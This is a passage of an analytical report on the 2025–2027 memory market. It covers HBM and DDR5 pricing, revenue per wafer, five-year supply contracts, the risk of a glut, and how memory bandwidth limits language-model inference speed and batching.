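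HBM prices fell because buyers had the stronger bargaining position. Nvidia began talks with all three makers in May 2025, and early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). In October, TrendForce (2025) still expected HBM contract prices to decline in 2026 because the three makers were competing harder and buyers had plenty of stock. SK hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Ma and Patterson's explanation leaves out this competition. Better yields may also have lowered prices, but makers don't publish their yields.

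### What a wafer earns as HBM and as DDR5

If a bit of HBM needs k times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, one wafer yields 1/k as many bits of HBM. The wafer therefore earns more as HBM only if

price per bit of HBM > k × price per bit of DDR5

Micron puts k at about three. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), relaying a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, puts it at four, and at 1.7 for GDDR7. A third estimate comes from HBM's shares of wafers and bits, which TrendForce forecast in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). If w is HBM's share of wafers and b its share of bits, then

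k = (w / b) / ((1 − w) / (1 − b))

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Implied k | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Because of rounding, k for 2026 could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 3.1. The wafer shares are for the end of each year, while the bit shares are for the whole year, so k is probably slightly too high. This k also compares HBM with all conventional DRAM, including phone memory. Three is a sensible central figure for k, and four is on the high side.

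In the spring of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. A maker that used three times as much wafer area per bit for HBM as for DDR5 therefore earned at least a third more revenue from a wafer of HBM. That gave makers a good reason to move capacity to HBM, which left less for buyers of other memory.

HBM's price premium over DDR5 disappeared within a year. By late 2025, DDR5 cost $0.65 per gigabit, according to the contents page of *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher*, a TrendForce report sold by GII Research. In the first quarter of 2026, a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $927, according to Counterpoint Research, which works out to $1.81 per gigabit. TrendForce estimates that HBM averages $1.74 per gigabit in 2026, so server DDR5 already cost more per bit. In December 2025, TrendForce had expected HBM3E still to cost one to two times as much as server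 DDR5 at the end of 2026.

TrendForce calculated that 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026. In late January, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) still described HBM as having meaningfully higher margins. It cited analysts' forecasts that conventional DRAM prices would rise 54–116% in 2026, depending on the maker, and that HBM prices would rise 1–22%.

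HBM prices did not keep up with DDR5 price increases, mainly because HBM is sold under annual contracts. Customers agree on volumes and prices for the following year, and makers plan production around those orders. DDR5 prices change at least every quarter, so makers could raise them several times while HBM stayed at prices largely settled before the shortage.

HBM4 contracts for 2027 will narrow the per-gigabit price gap with DDR5 but not close it, at least at recent DDR5 prices. Counterpoint expected the 64-gigabyte DDR5 module to reach about $1,500 in the third quarter of 2026, or $2.93 per gigabit. A 16-gigabit chip cost $48 in September, or $3.00 per gigabit. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

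| With DDR5 at $2.93 per gigabit | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 price needed to earn as much per wafer | $8.79 | $11.72 |
| Revenue per wafer, HBM4 at $3.00, compared with DDR5 | 34% | 26% |
| Revenue per wafer, HBM4 at $5.50, compared with DDR5 | 63% | 47% |

Even at the top of the range, HBM4 would bring in well under two-thirds as much revenue per wafer as DDR5. If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM4 (k = 3), the price of DDR5 would have to fall to $1.83 per gigabit before HBM4 at $5.50 earned the same per wafer.

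These figures somewhat exaggerate DDR5's lead. Server modules commonly carry a quarter more memory than their stated capacity to correct errors, so $1,500 may buy 640 gigabits at $2.34 per gigabit. With a k of three, HBM4 would then break even at about $7.00, which is still above the range. Long-term agreements also hold some sellers' server prices below the market, as 蘇 reported. Compared with Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit for all DRAM, HBM4 at $5.50 would nearly break even with a k of three. In October 2026, SK hynix's finance chief said only that the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly under the 2027 contracts (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

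### Why makers still produce HBM

Some memory makers moved capacity from HBM to DDR5 in late 2025, which made HBM scarcer and helped them raise its price. Yet TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to grow from 22% to 30% in 2027, so makers must consider more than average revenue per wafer when they allocate capacity.

One reason is that the price of DDR5 would fall if makers abandoned HBM. Moving the 22% of wafers used for HBM to conventional DRAM would raise the supply of conventional bits by about 28%. If each extra 1% of supply lowered the price by about 2%, as in the earlier illustration, the price would fall by 39% and revenue from conventional DRAM would drop by 22%. Makers would also lose their HBM sales.

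HBM also creates demand for other memory, because AI chips can't ship without HBM and the servers built around them need DDR5 or LPDDR and flash. TrendForce expects memory makers to divide wafers based on the outcome of HBM negotiations, while still producing enough HBM to support AI systems. Annual HBM contracts also give makers some certainty, which may justify a lower price if DDR5 prices could fall during the year.

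Memory makers can now bargain for higher HBM prices by telling Nvidia that the same wafer capacity would earn more as server modules. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports this explanation for the 2027 price increases. General-purpose servers therefore affect the price of HBM even though they don't use it.

### A fifth of the wafers, a tenth of the revenue

HBM's sales nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because conventional DRAM sales grew much faster.

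Counterpoint's published figures allow a rough estimate of the shares. In the third quarter of 2025 HBM made up 40% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue, and SK hynix had 35% of the whole DRAM market, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix tops DRAM market for three consecutive quarters* (2025). The company also had 56% of the HBM market. HBM's share of all DRAM revenue was therefore about

0.40 × 0.35 / 0.56 = 25%

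If HBM revenue doubled while total DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold, HBM's share fell to about 11% a year later. TrendForce expects HBM to make up 9% of DRAM bits in 2026, at an average price of $1.74 per gigabit. Counterpoint's average for all DRAM is $1.90, which would put HBM at a similar share, about 8% of revenue.

By these estimates, HBM used more than a fifth of DRAM wafers but brought in roughly a tenth of the revenue, so an average HBM wafer earned 30% to 45% as much as an average conventional one. The calculation combines figures from two research firms and compares annual shares with a single quarter's, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but TrendForce's own analysis of revenue per wafer also shows a large gap.

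For about a year, selling HBM was a worse business than selling ordinary server memory. As a result, SK hynix, which sold the most HBM, had its share of DRAM revenue fall from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, although its revenue more than tripled. MS Hwang of Counterpoint attributed the drop to the fall in HBM prices and to long-term agreements that SK hynix had signed earlier than its rivals, at prices that later looked low.

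### How much of the 2027 increase is cost

TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 121%, from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027. In August, TrendForce (2026) reported lower forecasts of about 79% from UBS and more than 50% from analysts cited by the Korean outlet Bloter. All of these forecasts could overstate how much more any one product will cost, because the average also rises when buyers switch from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4.

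HBM3E offers the best check because it will be an old product by 2027. 快科技 gives its recent price as about $1.50 per gigabit, and TrendForce expects $2.30–2.50 in 2027. That is a 53–67% increase, even though years of production experience should, if anything, have made HBM3E cheaper to produce. If HBM4's price rose in the same proportion, the change in mix would account for the remaining 1.3- to 1.4-fold increase in the average price.

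HBM4 costs more to make than HBM3E, but the difference is probably too small to explain its price. In May 2025, before the shortage, TrendForce expected HBM4 to sell at a premium of more than 30% because it is harder to make, compared with about 20% for HBM3E when it came out. Samsung has since quoted its main customers about $4 per gigabit for 2027, roughly 2.7 times HBM3E's recent price of about $1.50. A 30% premium would have raised that price to only $1.95. If HBM4 yields turned out to be low, manufacturing difficulty could explain part of the remaining $2, but most of it is more likely due to memory makers' bargaining position.

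Reports of contract prices vary. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry event in August that SK hynix would charge Nvidia $4 per gigabit, Broadcom $4.50 and AMD $5, according to *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). In October 권 reported that some of SK hynix's HBM4 had only reached the low $3 range after renegotiation. The companies haven't confirmed any of these prices. If the differences between customers are real, they are another sign that price depends on bargaining, because Nvidia, the largest buyer, would be paying the least for the same generation of memory.

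### Faster memory and the price of bandwidth

Data center demand seems to have sped up HBM's technical progress. From HBM in 2013 to HBM3 in 2022, mostly before the AI boom, bandwidth per stack grew 23% a year. From HBM3 to HBM4, it grew 26% a year at the standard's speed, or 38% at the speed Samsung says its HBM4 can sustain. Customers now pay more for faster stacks within the same generation, so makers have a reason to exceed the standard. According to TrendForce (2026), Nvidia's main aim for its next chip, Rubin Ultra, is faster memory connections. Nvidia could raise their speed to 14–16 gigabits per second if HBM4E is ready in time, but otherwise improved HBM4 might reach only 11–12. In August, TrendForce still saw uncertainty about yields and testing for the 12-die version.

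Nobody can observe how fast HBM would have improved without AI. The shift to 2,048 connections might have happened anyway, but later. Still, HBM, which has one main use and a few very rich customers, got faster at an increasing rate, while the capacity of ordinary DRAM dies grew more slowly than before.

Whether bandwidth also became cheaper depends on which prices one compares. The table's figures are based on a 36-gigabyte stack, with HBM3E running at its highest listed speed and HBM4 at Samsung's steady speed.

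| | Price per gigabit | Price per stack | GB/s | Price per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, recent price | $1.50 | $432 | 1,254 | $0.34 |
| HBM3E, 2027 forecast (midpoint) | $2.40 | $691 | 1,254 | $0.55 |
| HBM4, 2027 low forecast | $3.00 | $864 | 2,995 | $0.29 |
| HBM4, Samsung's quote | $4.00 | $1,152 | 2,995 | $0.38 |
| HBM4, 2027 high forecast | $5.50 | $1,584 | 2,995 | $0.53 |

At Samsung's quote, a customer moving from HBM3E in 2026 to HBM4 in 2027 would pay 167% more per bit but only about 12% more per GB/s. In 2027, bandwidth would cost 30% less with HBM4 at that price than with HBM3E. The new generation therefore makes bandwidth cheaper, but the general rise in prices roughly cancels the saving. A customer who runs HBM4 at the standard 8 gigabits per second per pin would pay more, at $0.56 per GB/s.

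Over the longer period, the evidence that bandwidth has become more expensive is reasonable but not conclusive. Ma and Patterson's series shows a 1.35-fold rise from 2023 to 2025, though its final figure was probably a forecast. HBM3E then became cheaper for a while, and 2027 contracts will push prices up again. None of these sources shows a steady fall in the price of bandwidth like the long decline in ordinary DRAM's price per bit.

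HBM is still by far the cheapest way to buy bandwidth. A 64-gigabyte DDR5 module at $1,500 delivers about 51 GB/s, or $29 per GB/s, which is about 76 times the price of the same bandwidth from HBM4 at Samsung's quote. DDR5's advantage was always its lower price per gigabyte, and it has lost much of that advantage. Because DDR5 is such a poor substitute, AI chip designers have little choice but to pay more for HBM, at least until alternatives such as high-bandwidth flash become available.

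The view that data centers drive progress therefore fits HBM's design well but its price badly. Growing orders have very likely lowered the cost of making each generation after its launch, but newer and taller stacks then raised it again. No maker publishes enough to show what HBM costs to make or which effect was larger.

Buyers can pay less for bandwidth by ordering shorter stacks. An 8-die HBM4 stack has the same connections as a 12-die stack but holds 24 gigabytes instead of 36. At $4 per gigabit, the 8-die stack would cost $768, or about $0.26 per GB/s instead of $0.38. With a fixed supply of dies, switching from 12 to 8 per stack also provides enough HBM for 50% more processors, each with a third less memory. People in the industry told Cantor that Nvidia preferred 8-die stacks for Rubin Ultra because it wanted to keep shipping about 15 million processors and couldn't get enough HBM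 for taller stacks.

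## Whether the shift is lasting or part of a price cycle

Data centers could remain the largest buyers of memory even if today's prices collapse. Phones and tablets took a growing share of DRAM in the early 2010s, although DRAM prices had dropped sharply in 2010. The evidence that the shift in buyers will last is better than the evidence that prices will stay high.

### How a shortage becomes a glut

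Memory prices swing widely because demand can change within weeks, while a new factory takes years to build and bring to full output. In a shortage, prices rise, makers earn record profits, and several of them order new factories at about the same time. The factories open together, often after demand has slowed. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) found that earlier booms tended to peak and reverse within one or two years.

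Makers keep producing when prices fall because they have already spent most of the money needed to make the chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 to make: $1 for materials, power and wages, and $1 for its share of the factory. At a price of $1.50, the maker reports a loss of 50 cents per chip, but if it stopped production, it would lose the whole $1 it had spent on the factory. Stopping saves money only when the price drops below $1. In bad slumps, makers have used as little as half of their capacity, compared with about 95% in booms.

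Supply can also grow without new buildings. A wafer made with Samsung's newest DRAM process, called 1c, yields about 70% more bits than one made with its older 1a process, according to Patel and colleagues. Engineers continue such upgrades during a slump, which adds to the surplus.

### Four earlier booms

| Boom | Main source of demand | Fall in DRAM prices afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Windows PCs | Over 60% |
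| 2009–2010 | Phones and early cloud data centers | About 46% by November 2010 |
| 2017–2018 | Servers | At least 53% by July 2019 |
| 2020–2021 | PCs, servers and other electronics during the pandemic | At least 26% in shops during 2022 |

The falls in the first two rows come from Patel and colleagues. The others are calculated from prices at dates that may miss the peak or the bottom, so the real falls were probably larger.

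The boom of 2017–2018 is the closest precedent because data center expansion was its main cause, according to TrendForce in SemiMedia's *TrendForce sees memory market topping foundry revenue in 2026* (2026). In the spring of 2017, while prices were still rising, the contract price of PC modules was about $6.75 per gigabyte. Makers' profits peaked in late 2018. Prices then fell, partly because cloud providers slowed their purchases and other customers used up their stocks just as new capacity arrived. By July 2019, PC modules cost $3.19 per gigabyte.

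The pandemic boom ended in a glut because device makers and cloud providers, fearing shortages, ordered two or three times what they needed. Suppliers couldn't tell how much their customers would use. The retail price of DDR4 fell by about a quarter during 2022. In the first quarter of 2023, the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Sandisk's flash business earned a gross margin of only 16% in the fiscal year that ended in mid-2024.

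### Five-year contracts

Binding customer contracts are the best reason to expect a different outcome this time. According to 박, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the industry's old long-term agreements weren't really long-term agreements, because they lasted 12 months and amounted to a handshake. Most of the new ones run for five years, and customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it.

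Such agreements covered 20–30% of supply in 2023–2025, according to *存储行业的定价权正在经历一次系统性重组* (研外之意, 2026). By September 2026 they covered about 70% of capacity at Samsung and SK hynix, 60% at Micron and 50% at the flash maker Kioxia, according to supply chain sources cited in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026). Some of these agreements may be planned but not yet signed. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that in late July Samsung had five-year deals with five data center customers and was still finishing talks with five more.

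Not all of these customers run data centers. Nine of Micron's 16 agreements are with smaller companies in the car industry. EconoTimes, citing a Korean newspaper, reported in November that Apple and Samsung were close to a multiyear DRAM deal starting in 2027. A phone maker rich enough to commit years ahead can reserve supply just as a cloud provider does.

Price terms differ by maker. Micron's largest agreements set a ceiling and a floor, and Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* explains that the price moves with the market every quarter between those limits:

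contract price = the market price, but never above the ceiling or below the floor

If the price ceiling is $100 and the floor is $40, a customer pays $100 when the market price is $130, $70 when it is $70, and $40 when it is $25.

The ceiling is roughly the market price of the second quarter of 2026. In *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Micron's management says the floor would give it a higher gross margin than its best quarter in any earlier boom, when the margin was in the low 60s. Brian Chin, a Stifel analyst quoted in the article, concluded that "the historical ceiling is now a floor." That is true of Micron's margin, but its price could still fall a long way. The price is 2.6 times cost at a margin of 62%, and 6.6 times cost at 84.9%, Micron's actual margin that quarter. If costs stay the same, the price could therefore fall by about 60% before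 reaching a floor set at a 62% margin, as much as DRAM prices fell in the 1990s. Mehrotra later described the floor margin as far above any past peak, but even if it were 70%, the price could drop by half.

Samsung's contracts limit how fast prices can fall. According to a Goldman Sachs comparison that 研外之意 summarized, the price can't drop more than 5% in a quarter but can rise without limit. Twelve quarterly cuts of 5% would lower the price by 46% (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54), so a fall that took less than a year in 2010 would take three years. Samsung would have much more time to cut its investment, but its customers would pay more than the market price in the meantime.

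SK hynix's new agreements have no price cap, according to the same comparison. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's estimate that price caps covered about half of all DRAM purchases by late 2026, because Micron sells only a fifth of the world's DRAM. Older agreements with caps may explain part of the difference.

### Whether buyers could get out

Mehrotra says Micron's customers have no contractual way out. Fourteen of the 16 agreements guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in total, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026). Customers have backed their commitments with $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in bank letters of credit.

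These guarantees equal about 22% of the minimum payments. Ignoring lawsuits, a customer that broke its contract would lose that 22% and could then buy the same memory on the open market. This would save money only if the market price fell below 78% of the floor price. With a floor 60% below the mid-2026 price, the market price would have to fall about 69% from its mid-2026 level. Micron could also sue for the remaining money, since S&P Global reports that the company described the $100 billion as contractually enforceable. A financially healthy cloud provider is therefore unlikely to break its contract in an ordinary slump.

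Renegotiation is a more realistic way out. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron depend on a handful of very large customers and will want their orders after 2030, so a customer with too much memory could ask to delay deliveries or switch to newer products. The contracts leave some room for this. Micron said on its earnings call (Platform Aeronaut, *MU 3Q26 transcript*) that the price ceiling in its largest agreements applies to existing products, so prices for future products are presumably still open.

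Sandisk's eight agreements guarantee it at least $93.9 billion, 研外之意 reported in August. That is roughly $20 billion a year, compared with revenue then running at about $42 billion a year. In October, Sandisk said that 95% of the customers in these agreements had investment-grade credit ratings, according to 赵. Those ratings make default less likely but don't ensure that the customers will need the flash.

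Contracts may also make prices more volatile for buyers without them. If customers are bound by contract to buy 60% of the world's supply and total demand drops 5% below supply, the whole surplus is in the remaining 40%, where it equals 12.5% of the supply. For the same reason, the current shortage hits phone and PC makers without contracts hardest, and they would be the first to benefit from a glut.

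### When the new factories open

Micron expects its first new Idaho factory to start producing wafers in mid-2027 and a second to start operating in late 2028. In Hiroshima, it expects to start installing machines at another new plant in the latter half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). SK hynix's new site at Yongin, South Korea, could add to DRAM supply from 2028, according to Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026).

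Forecasts of when this capacity will relieve the shortage range from 2028 to 2030, partly because a factory produces its first wafer well before it reaches full production. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that factories will begin raising output in the second half of 2027 and add substantially to supply in 2028. Counterpoint also points to 2028. Deloitte expects no new supply until 2029 or 2030, reasoning that makers often need three to five years to build a factory and raise its output. However, Deloitte takes the date from a press report, and Micron's schedule for Idaho is more specific. The evidence favors 2028 for the first sizable effect, with much more to follow in 2029.

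New factories tend to cost more per bit at first, because they start with low yields and the full expense of new equipment. Futurum Group says Micron has warned of this effect. If prices fall while several factories are still in that stage, lower prices and higher costs could both shrink margins.

High profits have led to new factories, as in every earlier cycle, but later than usual, which also explains why the boom has lasted so long. Samsung and SK hynix were still telling investment banks in late 2025 that they would be cautious about expanding, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), so little of the capacity they have ordered since then can open before 2028. Micron, by contrast, plans to raise its capital spending from $27 billion in fiscal 2026 to $45 billion in 2027.

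### Reasons to expect another glut

Chinese makers have more to gain from expanding than the three large DRAM companies because they are smaller sellers. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (December 2025) forecast that CXMT's capacity would grow more slowly until its new buildings were ready, but that its output would still grow much faster than the industry's. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that most of China's planned DRAM capacity should be available within two years. CXMT has about 9% of the world's DRAM revenue, and its share of bits may be similar. If so, raising its output by half, as YMTC appears to have done in flash over the past year, would add 4–5% to world supply.

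That addition would be large compared with the shortage. TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply in 2026 is only 1–2% below demand, yet prices more than quadrupled in a year. The gap is small partly because high prices have already reduced demand from phone and PC buyers, and TrendForce expects it to widen in 2027. But if such a small shortage can raise prices that much, a small surplus could also lower them a lot.

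Unfilled orders appear to greatly overstate the shortage. Kota Nosaka, who runs Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said in November that customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they asked for. If every customer ordered double because it expected to receive half, Micron could fill 50% of orders and still meet everyone's needs. A real shortage clearly exists, so double ordering can't explain the whole gap, but it may explain part of it.

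Buyers are also building stocks. A heading in TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) refers to DRAM buyers expanding "defensive stockpiling," and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and major manufacturers. Even modest stockpiling has a large effect on orders. If buyers use the same amount of memory each year but add four weeks of stock in the first year and run it down in the second, their orders go from about 8% above use (4/52) to 8% below it, a fall of about 14%.

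A cut in cloud providers' spending is the biggest risk, because their orders now determine memory prices. TrendForce notes that some of them have reported negative free cash flow, so they have to fund part of their investment by borrowing, selling shares or spending savings. If lenders became less willing to finance AI, or if AI revenue disappointed, these companies would have to slow their investment. Estimates of how much of their 2026 investment goes on memory range from about 30% (Deloitte) to 47% (TrendForce). Data centers take about 51% of DRAM bits, so a 4% cut in their purchases would remove 2% of world demand, about as much as the entire 2026 shortfall.

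In Lichtenberg's article, Vivek Arya of Bank of America called high memory prices a "tax" on data center investment, though he still recommended Micron's shares. If he is right, the boom could limit itself even if interest in AI doesn't fall, because a provider with a fixed budget can build fewer servers when memory costs more.

Weak consumer demand makes a glut more likely but should also make it less severe. TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027, so consumers won't absorb a sudden surplus at close to current prices. If prices dropped by half, however, makers of cheap phones could afford to return to the market and PC makers could restore the memory they have been cutting, so consumer demand would again keep factories full.

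HBM could also steady the market because makers produce it to order. TechInsights argues that memory is becoming less cyclical for this reason. But HBM now makes up only about a tenth of DRAM revenue, too little to stabilize the rest.

### TrendForce's forecast for 2027

At a presentation in Seoul in November 2026, TrendForce forecast smaller price increases for conventional DRAM in each half of 2027. The last column below compounds the midpoints.

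| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise on the previous quarter | Price at the midpoint, with Q4 2026 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 107.5 |
| Second | 3–8% | 113.4 |
| Third | 0–5% | 116.2 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 119.2 |

Prices would rise 8% over the year if every quarter came in at the bottom of its range (1.05 × 1.03 ≈ 1.08) and 31% if every quarter came in at the top (1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.31). Most of the increase comes in the first half, and Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around midyear. TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

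Memory makers disagree about how long the shortage will last, and so do independent researchers. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that Micron said in October the squeeze would tighten through 2028, though Micron has an obvious interest in customers believing this. Gartner's Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, expected DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030. Chiang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* that the Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029.

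A fall in 2028 wouldn't necessarily make memory cheap by past standards. The average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.2 to 4.5 times its level a year earlier. TrendForce's forecasts for the next five quarters would bring it to nearly six times that level by the end of 2027. A 60% drop from there would still leave the price at more than twice its third-quarter 2025 level. Returning to that level would take a fall of about 82%, more than in any of the four earlier slumps as measured here.

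### How well earlier forecasts did

TrendForce badly underestimated the rise in DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2025. In late October, a third of the way through the quarter, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast price increase for conventional DRAM from 8–13% to 18–23%. Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 40% that quarter, and TrendForce later wrote that contract prices of server DDR5 had risen substantially above market expectations.

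TrendForce's annual revenue forecasts missed by even more. The January figures below come from its *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026) and the May figures from its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026). The 2026 figures in the last column are calculated from its November forecasts for 2027.

| TrendForce forecast, $ billion | January 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
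|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM and flash revenue, 2026 | 552 | 889 | 1,006 |
| DRAM and flash revenue, 2027 | 843 | 1,280 | 1,569 |
| Flash revenue alone, 2026 | 147 | 271 | 325 |

In ten months, TrendForce raised its 2026 forecast by 82%, almost entirely because of prices. Its errors seem to have shrunk since then. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that conventional DRAM contract prices rose 13–18% in the third quarter. Revenue and shipments imply that the average price of all DRAM rose about 20%.

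The 2027 forecast could be too high, even though earlier forecasts were too low, because forecasters who extend recent trends underestimate prices on the way up and overestimate them near the top. TrendForce has already overestimated flash prices in this way. In July 2026, it expected the flash shortage to ease in the second half of 2027, partly because Chinese makers were expanding, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*. By November, it expected prices to start falling in the first quarter. The 8–31% range for DRAM therefore looks too narrow, and a fall in late 2027 is a real possibility.

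### What would separate a lasting shift from a cycle

Flash offers the earliest test of whether the shift will last. 박 reported in December that most flash makers had already committed half of their 2027 capacity under long-term agreements, yet TrendForce expects prices to fall. If they do, 2027 should show whether customers keep to those agreements when they could buy the same flash for less.

| What to watch | If the shift is lasting | If it is mainly a cycle |
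|---|---|---|
| Flash contracts in 2027 | Customers take the agreed volumes at or above the floor price | Makers lower the floors, postpone deliveries or return deposits |
| Cloud providers' stocks | Grow in line with the servers they install | Grow faster than that, until orders suddenly drop |
| DRAM makers' gross margins when the new factories are running | Stay above about 60% | Fall toward the 16–30% that Sandisk earned in fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
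| Cloud spending on memory when borrowing gets harder | Continues out of revenue from AI services | Falls within a few quarters |
| Data centers' share of DRAM bits after prices fall | Stays above half | Drops as phone and PC makers return |

The high prices could be part of a cycle even if the shift to data centers lasts. This would be the case if margins collapse in 2028 but data centers still buy most of the bits. If phone and PC makers instead regain their old share as soon as memory is affordable, data centers' majority will have depended on the shortage. Memory makers' revenue would fall in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

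## What this means for forecasts of bandwidth limits in training and inference

An AI chip running a model reads numbers from memory and does arithmetic on them. The two mostly happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the overall speed. Memory is usually slower when a trained model generates text, while arithmetic is slower in most training. Expensive HBM therefore limits text generation much more than most training.

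### Operations per byte

To find out what a computation waits for, divide the arithmetic it does by the data it moves:

operations per byte = arithmetic operations / bytes moved

A chip's break-even value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates this value for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. The H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second from memory, so it breaks even at about 295 operations per byte. When a workload does fewer operations per byte than that, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

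During prefill, the first of a language model's two phases, the model processes the whole prompt at once and applies each weight (a learned number) to every token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token and occupies two bytes at 16-bit precision, so an 8,000-token prompt involves about 8,000 operations per byte of weights. That is far more than it takes to keep the chip busy.

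During decode, the model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each one. For a single user, that is about one operation per byte read, so an H100 would use roughly 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity.

### A ceiling on decode speed

The bandwidth limit on decode is a simple division:

steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per step

Suppose a model reads 40 GB of weights per step on a chip with eight HBM4 stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin. The HBM4 standard specifies 2,048 GB per second for each stack, so the chip can read 16.4 TB per second. Each step then takes at least 2.4 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 410 steps per second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed wouldn't change that limit, but running the stacks at the speed Samsung reports for its HBM4 would raise it to about 600.

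Real systems are slower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures the gap by dividing the shortest possible step time, calculated as above, by the median of 30 measured step times. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, fitted a similar formula to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open model. In the best fit, chips used 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and each token took a fixed 5 milliseconds more. With those losses, the example would drop from 410 steps a second to about 76. The 30% figure also reflects time spent moving data between chips, so a model that fits on one chip should do better.

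### Why batching helps, and where it stops

A chip can serve many requests in the same step, reading each weight once and using it for one new token in every request. This reduces the time spent reading weights per token. Singh calculates that an H100 would need about 295 simultaneous requests before arithmetic on 16-bit weights took as long as reading them.

Requests can't usually share their KV caches, though, because each one holds a different text:

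bytes read per step = weights + (requests × KV cache per request)

The table applies the formula to the open model Llama 3 70B running on the chip with eight HBM4 stacks. The model's 70 billion weights would fit in 40 GB at about 4.6 bits each, and its KV cache takes 327,680 bytes per token at 16-bit precision. "Context" is the amount of text the model has already processed for each request.

| Requests | Context, tokens each | GB read per step | Steps per second | Tokens per second, all requests |
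|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 43 | 384 | 384 |
| 16 | 8,000 | 82 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 8,000 | 208 | 79 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 82 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 128,000 | 250 | 66 | 330 |

Sixteen requests with 8,000 tokens of context each make the chip read as much data as one request with 128,000, but they produce 16 times as many tokens. However large the batch, total output cannot exceed 6,250 tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of context, or about 390 with 128,000, because at those rates the chip would spend all its time reading KV caches.

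Memory capacity also limits how many requests the chip can serve at once. Eight 36 GB stacks hold 288 GB, enough for the weights and 94 requests with 8,000 tokens of context each, or only five with 128,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations take up so much HBM that operators have to move parts of the cache to other memory.

Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down every user. In the table, going from 16 requests to 64 raises total output by 58% and cuts each user's speed by 61%, so a company that promises fast answers can't overcome a bandwidth shortage with larger batches alone. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, along with the limits set by arithmetic and by the network between chips.

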